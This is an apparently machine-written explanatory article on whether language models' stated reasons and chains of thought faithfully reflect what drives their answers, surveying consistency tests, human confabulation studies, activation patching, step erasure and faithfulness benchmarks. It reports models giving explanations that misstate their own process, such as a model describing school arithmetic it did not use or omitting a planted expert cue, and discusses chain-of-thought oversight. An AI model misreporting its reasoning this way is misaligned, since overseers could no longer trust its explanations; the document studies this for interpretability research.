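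Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Such a model could approve an action and then decline a bet with the same odds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it may have one underlying degree of belief but convert it into decisions differently in each format. Cautious people also treat bets differently, so the gap need not be an error. The gap had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

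### Why a stable belief doesn't establish stable reasons

The result is good evidence that capable models behave as if they held a steady opinion on each case, but it doesn't show why they held it. One of the patients was a 70-year-old Black man with no history of diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. Suppose a model puts his risk at 25% in two replies, but cites his age in the first, then calls his age unimportant and cites his race in the second. The explanations contradict each other, but z is 0.25 both times. Smolin and Wilder had the models write out their reasoning before each answer, but analysed only the answers.

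A simple formula that adds points for age and diabetes would also do well on the test, even though it gives no reasons, because its score for each patient would predict every decision made from that score. To find out what a model's opinion depends on, researchers have to change one detail at a time, such as the patient's age or race, but these cases differed in many ways at once.

Smolin and Wilder also tested answers given after written reasoning. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece usually still predicted answers given after another, but less well than they predicted answers given after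 the same piece.

So the written text did influence the model's opinion, though either its reasons or its conclusion may have been responsible. The prompt asked how likely the claim was, and a text that ends by calling the player "quite suspicious" will raise the model's next estimate whatever argument came before. The result also shows that a model's opinion partly forms within a conversation. A model can therefore reach different opinions about the same patient in two conversations, and give different reasons, without misreporting anything in either.

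### How a constant bias makes reasons vary

A model's stated reasons sometimes change because the actual cause of its decisions stays the same. For example, a lending model might score an applicant's finances, add 5 points for people from one town, and approve anyone who totals at least 60. Its explanations mention only finances.

| Finance score | Applicant from elsewhere | Applicant from the town | What the two explanations imply |
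|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Total 50, refused | Total 55, refused | These finances are too weak |
| 57 | Total 57, refused | Total 62, approved | These finances are too weak, and also strong enough |
| 65 | Total 65, approved | Total 70, approved | These finances are strong enough |

The bonus is a stable reason in the sense that it is a cause of the decisions and applies equally to every applicant from the town. That stability leads to the contradiction in the middle row. The finances are identical but the decisions differ, so a model that explains both by finances alone has to treat the same finances as sufficient in one case and insufficient in the other. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite interpretations of the same debt ratio in its loan decisions. A consistent bias towards answering yes could similarly produce contradictory explanations about page counts and release dates.

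A constant bias leaves a pattern across many pairs. In the example, contradictions occur only for scores from 55 to just under 60, and they always favour the applicant from the town. If the lending model had no stable reason and decided borderline cases at random, applicants from the town would lose as often as they gained. A tester can distinguish bias from randomness by checking which applicants the contradictions favour over hundreds of pairs, but not by looking at a single pair.

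A model can have stable causes for its answers without having reasons in the everyday sense of considerations that support an answer. An interpretationist could credit the lending model with a preference for the town, because the preference predicts its decisions. But a habit of writing "yes" also predicts answers, even though it isn't a belief about anything and nobody would offer it as a justification.

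### Reasons that are stable only locally

The town bonus applies to every loan. Other causes may work steadily within one topic, wording or conversation and differently outside it.

The uniformity requirement rules out stability that holds only within a single topic. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, an internal state that marks true claims about numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail this requirement, although the model might reason reliably about numbers. The betting results suggest that reasons can be stable within one wording but not across wordings, since a weaker model could apply one threshold to bets and another to equivalent votes. The experiment with shared reasoning suggests that reasons can also be stable within a conversation, because answers that followed the same text resembled one another.

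Researchers who repeat each input to rule out chance can also distinguish local stability from no stability. But the town bonus would look like local stability too, because the model's stated view of a borderline applicant's finances would depend on the town every time. Repetition shows that the stated reasons are steady for each input, but researchers need to change the suspected cause separately to find out whether those reasons have one cause or two.

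Stability is trivial if the range of prompts is narrow enough. With random sampling turned off, a model should give the same reason every time it gets exactly the same prompt, but we can't use that reason to predict anything about other prompts. Goldstein and Lederman's condition against slicing too finely guards against the same problem. Anyone who claims that a model has stable reasons therefore has to specify the range of prompts. A model's reasons might be stable across paraphrases of a question about page counts but change when the question is reversed.

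### People's explanations of their own choices

People also give false accounts of their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

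The position of the stockings consistently biased people's choices in one direction, but their explanations referred to something else. An explanation could still be partly true. Someone may have found the last pair they examined softer. Their explanation would then describe that impression correctly but omit its cause.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their actions by drawing on common ideas about why anyone would act that way. They cited experiments in which observers who were told only about the situation named much the same influences as the participants did. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanation provided most of the predictive benefit of a model's own.

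In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 such trials. Including switches they reported suspecting only later, they detected no more than 26%.

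Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman originally chosen wore none. The participants' original preferences may still have been stable. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for an answer without consulting whatever led to their own answer, but it provides little evidence about how they made their original choice.

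In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios to complete. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the researchers replaced "coffee" with "stew", fewer than 1% did. Someone who reasoned from the rule that food away from the stove cools down would have chosen "colder" in both cases.

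Readers may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, so part of the gap could reflect how they understood the story. But carelessness is a poor explanation. When 70 other people saw some scenarios twice, their accuracy correlated at 0.60 between the two viewings, and the researchers estimated that an error was 3.84 times as likely the second time if the person had made one the first time. Some participants justified their wrong answers. Their responses were fairly stable for a given scenario but didn't carry over to a nearly identical one.

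The models were sensitive to many of the same details as people. Across scenario types, the scores of one small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. Stronger models resembled people less, avoiding many common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people.

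### Does human inconsistency weaken the inference?

Contradictory or invented explanations don't prove that a model has no stable reasons. If they did, these experiments would prove that people have none either, which few would accept. Smolin and Wilder make the same point about beliefs, noting that people also respond to framing, act against their stated opinions and give inconsistent probabilities.

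The human results don't make a model's explanations more reliable, though. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's stated reasons are often a poor guide to their real ones, not that shoppers choose stockings for no reason. A contradiction likewise supports the conclusion that a model's stated reasons are often a poor guide to its real ones.

The comparison does support treating stability as a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent and ask only that a model's be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. How much coherence is enough depends on the use. Degrees of belief that rank 90% of patient pairs correctly may be good enough for predicting which patients a model will recommend for screening, but they wouldn't reassure a patient who wants to know whether race affected the recommendation.

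Similar mistakes also don't make people and models equivalent. The participant who picked one photograph was clearly the same person who then explained picking the other, but philosophers still dispute whether two conversations with a model involve one subject or two. Studdiford and Lupyan add that the people who made mistakes in their scenarios can recognise them on reflection. Their study compared answers, so it doesn't show whether models' explanations go wrong in the same way as people's.

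The researchers in the human experiments also had facts they could check people's explanations against. Nisbett and Wilson knew that quality couldn't explain the choices, because the stockings were identical. Johansson and colleagues knew which face each person had picked, because they had switched the photographs. But someone who finds two contradictory explanations from a language model usually doesn't know what produced either answer.

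## How do causal interventions test a stated reason?

Causal interventions directly test whether a model's stated reason caused its answer, by changing the reason and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model answers that one book is longer than another because it has 700 pages and the other has 500. If the answer depends on the stated page count, changing the 700 to 300 should reverse it.

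Researchers can change the page count in the written reasoning and have the model continue from there. They can also leave the text unchanged and alter the model's internal activity at the point where it generates the page count.

### Editing the written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, showing that the edited step affected its answer.

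They made four kinds of edit:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer.
- They added a mistake to one step and let the model write the rest.
- They reworded the reasoning.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

The first two edits test whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all, and the results varied widely by subject. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. Rewording made almost no difference to accuracy, and dots did not improve it. The benefit of reasoning seems to come from its content, not from extra computing time or information hidden in the phrasing.

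Text edits are hard to interpret whether or not the model's answer changes. If it does, the model may be reacting to a transcript that no longer fits the question and that it would never have written itself. If the answer stays the same, the model may have worked out the missing information again, or the mistake may have been too weak to matter, as Le and colleagues found for many inserted mistakes. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to find out how the model reached its answers.

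### Activation patching step by step

As a language model processes text, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each token. Later layers and later tokens build on these numbers, which are the model's internal activity. Activation patching copies some of them from one run into another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and save its internal activity.
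2. Run it on an altered prompt that leads to a different answer.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the activity at chosen places with the saved activity.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the original answer.

The result is often a fraction,

(patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score),

where each score measures how strongly the model favours the original answer. If the score is 5 on the original prompt, 1 on the altered prompt and 4 after patching, the patch has restored 3/4 of the difference.

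Almost any damage to a model's activity can change its answer, so an intervention gives better evidence when it produces a specific, predicted answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The researchers suppressed the activity that represented Texas and added activity that represented California, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento, which random damage would be very unlikely to produce.

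### Both tests on the same reasoning steps

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied text editing and activation patching to reasoning that models had written themselves. They chose a task in which every intervention has a predicted answer. The prompt lists facts about invented names, so the model can't answer from memory, and answering the question takes two to six lookups.

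An example two-step prompt gives three facts: the teacher of Wumpit is Grolen, the guard of Grolen is Tarvik, and the guard of Belmo is Fendu. The model has to name the guard of Wumpit's teacher. It writes Grolen for step 1, Tarvik for step 2, and Tarvik as its answer.

To test step 1, the researchers prepare a second prompt in which Wumpit's teacher is Belmo, which makes Fendu the right answer. They then return to the original prompt. For the text edit, they replace "Grolen" with "Belmo" in step 1, delete everything after it and let the model continue. For the patch, they leave "Grolen" in the text but, as the model processes that name, replace the model's activity at one layer with the activity recorded when it wrote "Belmo" for the second prompt.

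| | Name written in step 1 | Activity at step 1 | Answer if the model uses step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Grolen | Grolen | Tarvik |
| Text edit | Belmo | Belmo | Fendu |
| Patch | Grolen | Belmo, from the patched layer onwards | Fendu |

A model that works only from the facts in the prompt, and doesn't use the steps it writes, will still answer Tarvik after either intervention. The researchers count any third answer as a disruption, which shows only that the intervention disturbed the model. After a successful patch, the transcript no longer makes sense, because step 1 names Grolen but step 2 gives Belmo's guard.

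The full set has 250 items, 50 of each length. The items have 1,000 steps in total, each with its own altered prompt, and a program confirmed the predicted answer in every case. The researchers intervened only on items that the model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B, two small open models.

Four controls checked the patching:

- Random position: the researchers inserted the same activity at a place where the model wasn't stating a step.
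- Underlying fact: they patched the name in the prompt's own list of facts, then let the model write all its reasoning afresh. They treated this as the highest rate that patching could achieve.
- After the answer: they patched once the model had already answered, which should have no effect and had none.
- Unrelated name: they inserted a name from another item. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

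The table shows how often each intervention on Qwen3-4B led to the predicted answer. The patching figures are for layer 8 of 36, the study's main layer.

| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patching a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the underlying fact | 83% |
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |

Most of the stated steps therefore influenced the answer in the way their content implied.

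On steps tested both ways, text editing produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching. Only the text edit did so in 111 cases, and only the patch in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps, and recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds.

But part of the gap may come from weaknesses in patching. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where the model can still read it as it continues, whereas a text edit removes the name from the step entirely. When the two names differed in length, the patch also covered only part of the name. Even patching the underlying fact produced the predicted answer less often than text editing did, so an intervention can exceed 83%.

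### Difficulty, model size and choice of layer

The gap was largest on the easiest items, which had two steps, and fell from 20.2 points there to 6.6 points on items with six. Patching succeeded about equally often at every length (75% to 79%), so the gap must have narrowed because text editing worked less often on longer items.

The design of the items may explain some of this. The last step of each item names the final answer, so a model can follow an edit there just by copying the name. That step makes up half of the steps in a two-step item, compared with a sixth in a six-step item.

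Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps. At its best middle layer, patching led to the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases, and text editing did so in 67.6%. The patching rate fell from 68.4% on two-step items to 29.7% on six-step items, while the text-editing rate stayed 9 to 19 points higher. On long items, the smaller model's steps often had little effect on its answer, even though the researchers had kept only items it got right.

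Lanham and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer less often in a 175-billion-parameter model than in a 13-billion-parameter one. The tasks may account for the difference. A larger model can answer many science questions without written reasoning, but neither Qwen model could have learned who teaches Wumpit from its training. The newer study also tested only two models, so the effect of size is uncertain.

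In Qwen3-4B, patching worked best in the early and middle layers and had no effect by layer 20, presumably because the model had already read the name from earlier layers. Patching at layer 4 gave a rate of 78.3%, slightly higher than at layer 8, but patching so early is close to swapping the word itself. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) notes the same problem in an experiment on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

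All these results come from artificial lookup tasks run on two small models from the same family, which always output the most likely next word. Reasoning about mathematics or medicine may work differently.

They also can't show how reliable consistency tests are. Text editing forces a changed step on a model within a single problem, while a consistency test looks for contradictions between explanations the model wrote freely for two inputs. The 11.4-point gap is therefore not an error rate for consistency tests. It isn't strictly an error rate for text editing either, because patching is an imperfect standard.

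### Patching explanations written after the answer

An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, so changing the explanation can't test whether the stated reason produced the answer. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, instead use activation patching to test whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input in the same layers.

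To compute a score called Causal Faithfulness, researchers first replace a few words of the input so that the right answer changes. Then they restore the model's original activity at one token and one layer at a time, and record how much each restoration raises the probability of the original answer. The results form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. The researchers make a second grid for the explanation. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which is 1 when the patterns match, around 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed.

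The researchers tested six Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The versions trained as assistants generally scored higher than those trained only to predict text. When the task was to recognise statements that defy common sense, the smallest model scored −0.06 in its text-prediction version and 0.44 in its assistant version, while the largest scored 0.39 and 0.51 respectively.

A high score doesn't mean that the explanation is true. In one example, the premise describes two girls in a room with blue curtains. The model correctly answered that we can't infer that the curtains are red, but explained that the sentence gives no information about their colour. This explanation is false, yet it scored 0.74. The words about the curtains may well have influenced both the answer and the explanation in similar ways, and the score measures only where the influence came from.

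The method also needs a separate run for every combination of token and layer, and the replacement words must take up as many tokens as the originals.

### Erasing a reasoning step from the model

Deleting "penguins can't fly" from a chain of thought leaves the information in the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to erase the information from the parameters.

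In one test, researchers split a chain of thought into sentences and take a fresh copy of the model for each one. They briefly train the copy to make that sentence's content words less likely, changing only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They then have the copy answer the original question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, they count the whole chain of thought as faithful.

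The test works only for questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. If the answers differed, the researchers couldn't assume that the written reasoning had anything to do with the direct answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reuses the method, also notes this restriction.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the chains of thought passed the erasure test. Tutek and colleagues also ran a text-editing test that inserts a mistake. More chains counted as faithful under erasure than under text editing in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3 8B on difficult science questions, 39.6% counted as faithful under erasure and 16.2% under text editing.

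Tutek and colleagues therefore suspect that text editing understates faithfulness, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that it overstates it. Both could be right, because a model can recover a deleted science fact from memory and keep its answer, but it can't recover invented names that way. The erasure test also accepts any change of answer, while the lookup test requires a predicted one. A text-editing score alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on faithfulness.

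The researchers consider their rates a lower bound, since a model may have several routes to an answer and erasing one can leave another intact. That holds only if the erasure does no other damage. On StrategyQA, erasing a step from Llama 3 8B also changed its answers to an average of 4.3% of the other questions in the set. The chains had about five steps each, so if this damage occurred independently with each erasure, it would change at least one answer in about 20% of chains. The measured rate was 30.7%. The true share of accidental changes is probably lower than 20%, because some of the other questions may have needed the erased fact.

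A chain can also pass because one of its sentences merely states the conclusion. Erasing "so the answer is B" may well make B less likely, but this reveals little about why the model chose B.

When erasure changed the model's answer both with and without written reasoning, the new chain of thought also supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, according to a language-model judge. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer were a poor guide to which steps mattered, with a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing the step.

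### A reported method that the model did not use

The tests described so far change a stated step and check whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached an answer, then compared this with the model's own account.

The researchers first built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's activity using millions of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to draw a graph of which features influenced which others for a particular prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude, they then altered the same features in Claude to check that the effects matched.

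For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and showed the model using its two paths rather than the school method.

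An intervention supported this account of the last digit. The same 6-and-9 feature is active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume, if the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. If so, the model may describe the method taught in school for every sum, in which case its false explanations would never contradict one another.

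Circuit tracing can also support an explanation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when the model found the square root of 0.64, its activity included the intermediate step it reported. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence that it had.

These are selected examples. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Understanding how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

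### Patching between the two members of a pair

No published study appears to have patched activity between two inputs that led a model to give contradictory explanations, though such a test would be possible on an open model. In one example of such a contradiction, Gemini 1.5 Pro put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages, then at about 600 when researchers reversed the comparison with *House of Leaves*, which it put at around 700.

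If an open model did the same, researchers could record its activity at the "600" and insert it at the "800" in its reply to the first question. If the answer changed from yes to no, the page count was a cause of the answer. If it remained yes, something else probably determined it. The test wouldn't show why the model had produced two page counts. A leaning towards yes might have influenced the number, which then determined the answer. To investigate that, researchers would have to replace the activity at the question, before the model had written any number.

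The closest existing work compares only answers. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied 158 pairs in which rewording a question about a chest X-ray changed the answer given by MedGemma 4B, a medical model. They traced part of the effect to a feature that was strongly active for formal wording, such as "Is there evidence of X?", and much less active for casual wording, such as "Can you see X?" Formal wording made the model more likely to answer no.

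Removing the difference in this one feature restored an average of 45% of the model's original preference between yes and no, and brought back the original answer in 23 pairs. The tone of the question was therefore one cause of the contradictory answers, but not the only one. In a related experiment, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a pair about fluid around the lungs in which patching the same feature restored the original answer of yes. Neither study examined the reasons the model gave, so we don't know whether its explanations also contradicted each other.

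Some attempts to find a cause in this way fail. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave DeepSeek-14B exam questions with and without a statement that an expert favoured a wrong option. On 48 questions, the model was right without the statement and switched to the expert's option with it. In seven different tests, the researchers copied the model's activity from the runs without the statement into the runs with it. Copying at some places seemed to restore the right answer in an initial scan, but the effect disappeared in stricter tests.

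The expert's influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it. About 73% of the chains of thought in the cases Li and colleagues examined mentioned the expert. But without a place to intervene, they couldn't test whether those mentions accurately described how the expert's opinion affected the answer.

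## Which tests hold up when the true cause is known?

Two tests of the same explanation can disagree. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup experiments, text editing led to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. The researchers did not know the true cause, so they could not tell which figure was more accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank had the same problem when they compared eight tests.

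Researchers can check a test of explanations on cases where they already know why the model answered as it did. They can create such cases by changing which claims a model treats as true, or by adding something to the prompt that measurably changes its answers.

### Same answer, different known reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, change a model's beliefs through knowledge editing, which alters chosen facts and aims to leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact. In one example, they edit one version of a model to believe that Berlin is the capital of France, and another to believe that London is. Both versions should answer no to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful only to the first version, and "No, because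 London is the capital of France" only to the second.

To check a faithfulness measure, the researchers apply it to the Berlin version twice, once with each explanation. The measure is right if it gives the Berlin explanation the higher score. They call the share of correct verdicts diagnosticity, and a tie counts as half:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

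A perfect measure scores 1, and one that picks at random scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the measure favours the false explanation more often than the true one.

The benchmark has four tasks:

- Fact checking works like the Paris example. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version says no because it believes she is a researcher, and the other because it believes she is a lawyer.
- In the analogy task, the model completes sentences such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One version can reason from capitals. The researchers have changed some capitals in the other, which can reason only that each city lies in its country.
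- In object counting, the model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two in both versions, because the edited one counts the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture.
- The multi-step task uses 200 questions from StrategyQA. The two versions differ in one fact in the chain of reasoning but reach the same answer.

In the main experiments, the researchers edited Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B by putting the new facts at the start of the prompt. They supplied the explanations themselves so that each clearly reflected its edit.

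### The measures in the comparison

Zaman and Srivastava compared six measures. Four, from Lanham and colleagues, alter a chain of thought: early answering (cutting it short), adding mistakes, paraphrasing, and filler tokens (replacing it with dots). The fifth is simulatability, and the sixth is Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP has one form for post-hoc explanations and another for chains of thought, so the comparison has seven sets of scores.

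Lanham and colleagues checked only whether an alteration changed the answer, while Zaman and Srivastava measured how much it lowered the probability of the original answer. They count a large drop as a sign of faithfulness, except under paraphrasing, where the probability should stay the same because the meaning does.

CC-SHAP assumes that the words that matter for the answer should matter in similar proportions for the explanation. It measures each word's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the word adds to the probability of the output across different selections of the other words.

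In an invented example, a model is asked whether penguins can fly, and the two important words are "penguins" and "fly". The model answers no with a probability of 20% when both words are hidden, 60% when only "penguins" is visible, 30% when only "fly" is visible, and 90% when both are. "Penguins" adds 40 points on its own and 60 when "fly" is already visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 50 points. "Fly" adds 10 or 30 points, so its value is 20. Dividing each value by the total of 70 gives shares of 0.71 and 0.29.

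Repeating the calculation for each word of the explanation and averaging the results gives a second set of shares. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two sets. If the explanation also has shares of 0.71 and 0.29, the score is 1. If the shares are reversed, the score is about 0.69. Input words can also lower a probability, which makes their shares negative, so scores can go down to −1.

CC-SHAP doesn't need edited inputs, and Parcalabescu and Frank found that its scores barely changed when they repeated the test. The other tests varied much more, because the models wrote different explanations each time. But CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example, and it requires output probabilities that providers of closed models often withhold.

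Like Yeo and colleagues' Causal Faithfulness score, CC-SHAP can also miss a false explanation that depends on the right words. The Berlin and London explanations both depend on "Paris", "capital" and "France". Zaman and Srivastava left the inserted facts out of the calculation, so CC-SHAP could not use the word "Berlin" in the prompt to tell the two explanations apart.

### The counterfactual-edit test

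The comparison could not include one well-known test, from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). The test inserts words into an input until the model's prediction changes, then checks whether the new explanation mentions any of the inserted words. If it doesn't, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. For the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", the model chose neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers' editing program inserted "blue" before "suit", the model correctly chose contradiction, since the suit is black, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." Adding the colour had changed the prediction, but the explanation didn't mention the colour.

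The program tried four insertions at each of four random positions. Across four types of model and three datasets, 24% to 44% of the inputs had an insertion that changed the prediction but did not appear in the explanation. With random adjectives and adverbs, the range was 20% to 42%. Atanasova and colleagues expect that more attempts would expose more failures, and they warn against reading the percentages as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

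This test requires the model to write a new explanation for the edited input, but Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark supplies two fixed explanations, so the test has nothing to compare. Searches for contradictory pairs also require new explanations. The benchmark did not include them either, so it provides no direct evidence of how reliable they are. The nearest check on this kind of method is the one with planted biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

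Researchers could use the Berlin version as a check for contradictory pairs. If it gave London as its reason and then denied that London is the capital of France, the two replies would contradict each other, and the researchers would know which one was false.

### Scores by task

The table shows diagnosticity for Qwen and then Gemma.

| Measure | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
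|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
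| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler-tokens measure was the only one to beat chance on every task with both models, and Zaman and Srivastava rank it best overall. Each of the other five scored below 0.5 in at least one case, though simulatability fell only slightly below. On the multi-step questions, which were the hardest, only CC-SHAP on Gemma's post-hoc explanations scored clearly above chance, apart from filler tokens.

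Simulatability did badly because this version of the test nearly always produces a tie, a problem that has little to do with the test's usual purpose. A small model predicts the answer to the original question with and without the explanation. The Berlin and London explanations both support the answer "no", so they lead to the same prediction. Mayne and colleagues instead ask for predictions about related cases. On "Is Berlin the capital of France?", the two explanations would lead to opposite predictions, and only the true one would match the Berlin version's answer.

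Ties also explain why the original yes/no tests did worse than the new scores. On fact checking with Qwen, the yes/no form of the filler-token test scored exactly 0.50, while the probability-based form scored 0.83. Replacing the explanation with dots can lower the model's confidence without changing its answer, and a yes/no test does not detect that drop.

### How secure is the answer key?

The scores are informative only if the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured the likelihood of each explanation under the edited model, assuming that a model assigns higher likelihood to statements that fit its beliefs. The faithful explanation had the higher likelihood in almost every fact-checking pair, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The researchers suspect that the models' knowledge of real capitals interfered. The analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's swing from 0.32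 to 0.94, may therefore reflect failed edits as much as the quality of the measures.

The lead of filler tokens also depended on the editing method. Their score fell to 0.50 on both fact checking and object counting when the researchers edited Qwen's parameters, using a method called MEMIT, instead of its prompt. MEMIT's edits often failed on fact checking, which may explain the low score there. Failed edits can't easily explain the object counting score, because MEMIT's edits worked better than the prompt edits on that task.

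With explanations that Qwen wrote itself, the filler-token test scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, and paraphrasing became the best measure. On the analogies and counting questions, many of those explanations did not reflect the edits, so the answer key was again uncertain. Scores did not improve steadily with model size. On the analogies, the filler-token test scored 0.93 with the 7-billion-parameter assistant version of Qwen, 0.36 with 32 billion parameters and 0.22 with 72 billion. On object counting, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.94 and then fell to 0.90 across the same three sizes.

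Filler tokens may have succeeded in the main experiment because the faithful explanation agrees with the fact inserted in the prompt, while the unfaithful one conflicts with it. An explanation that agrees with the prompt probably raises the model's confidence more, so replacing it with dots lowers that confidence more. This test is close to Zhao and Daumé's measure, which compares a model's confidence with and without its explanation. Such a test can expose an explanation that cites something the model doesn't treat as true. However, an explanation can also cite real facts and leave out the actual cause, as in the loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. The benchmark contains no cases built to test for such omissions.

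### A planted cause that explanations rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studies omissions by planting the cause in the prompt. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying a domain expert had concluded that a particular option was correct, but that option was always wrong. The models also answered every question without the sentence, which shows how much difference it made.

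| Model | Rise in choices of the named wrong option | Explanations that credit the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

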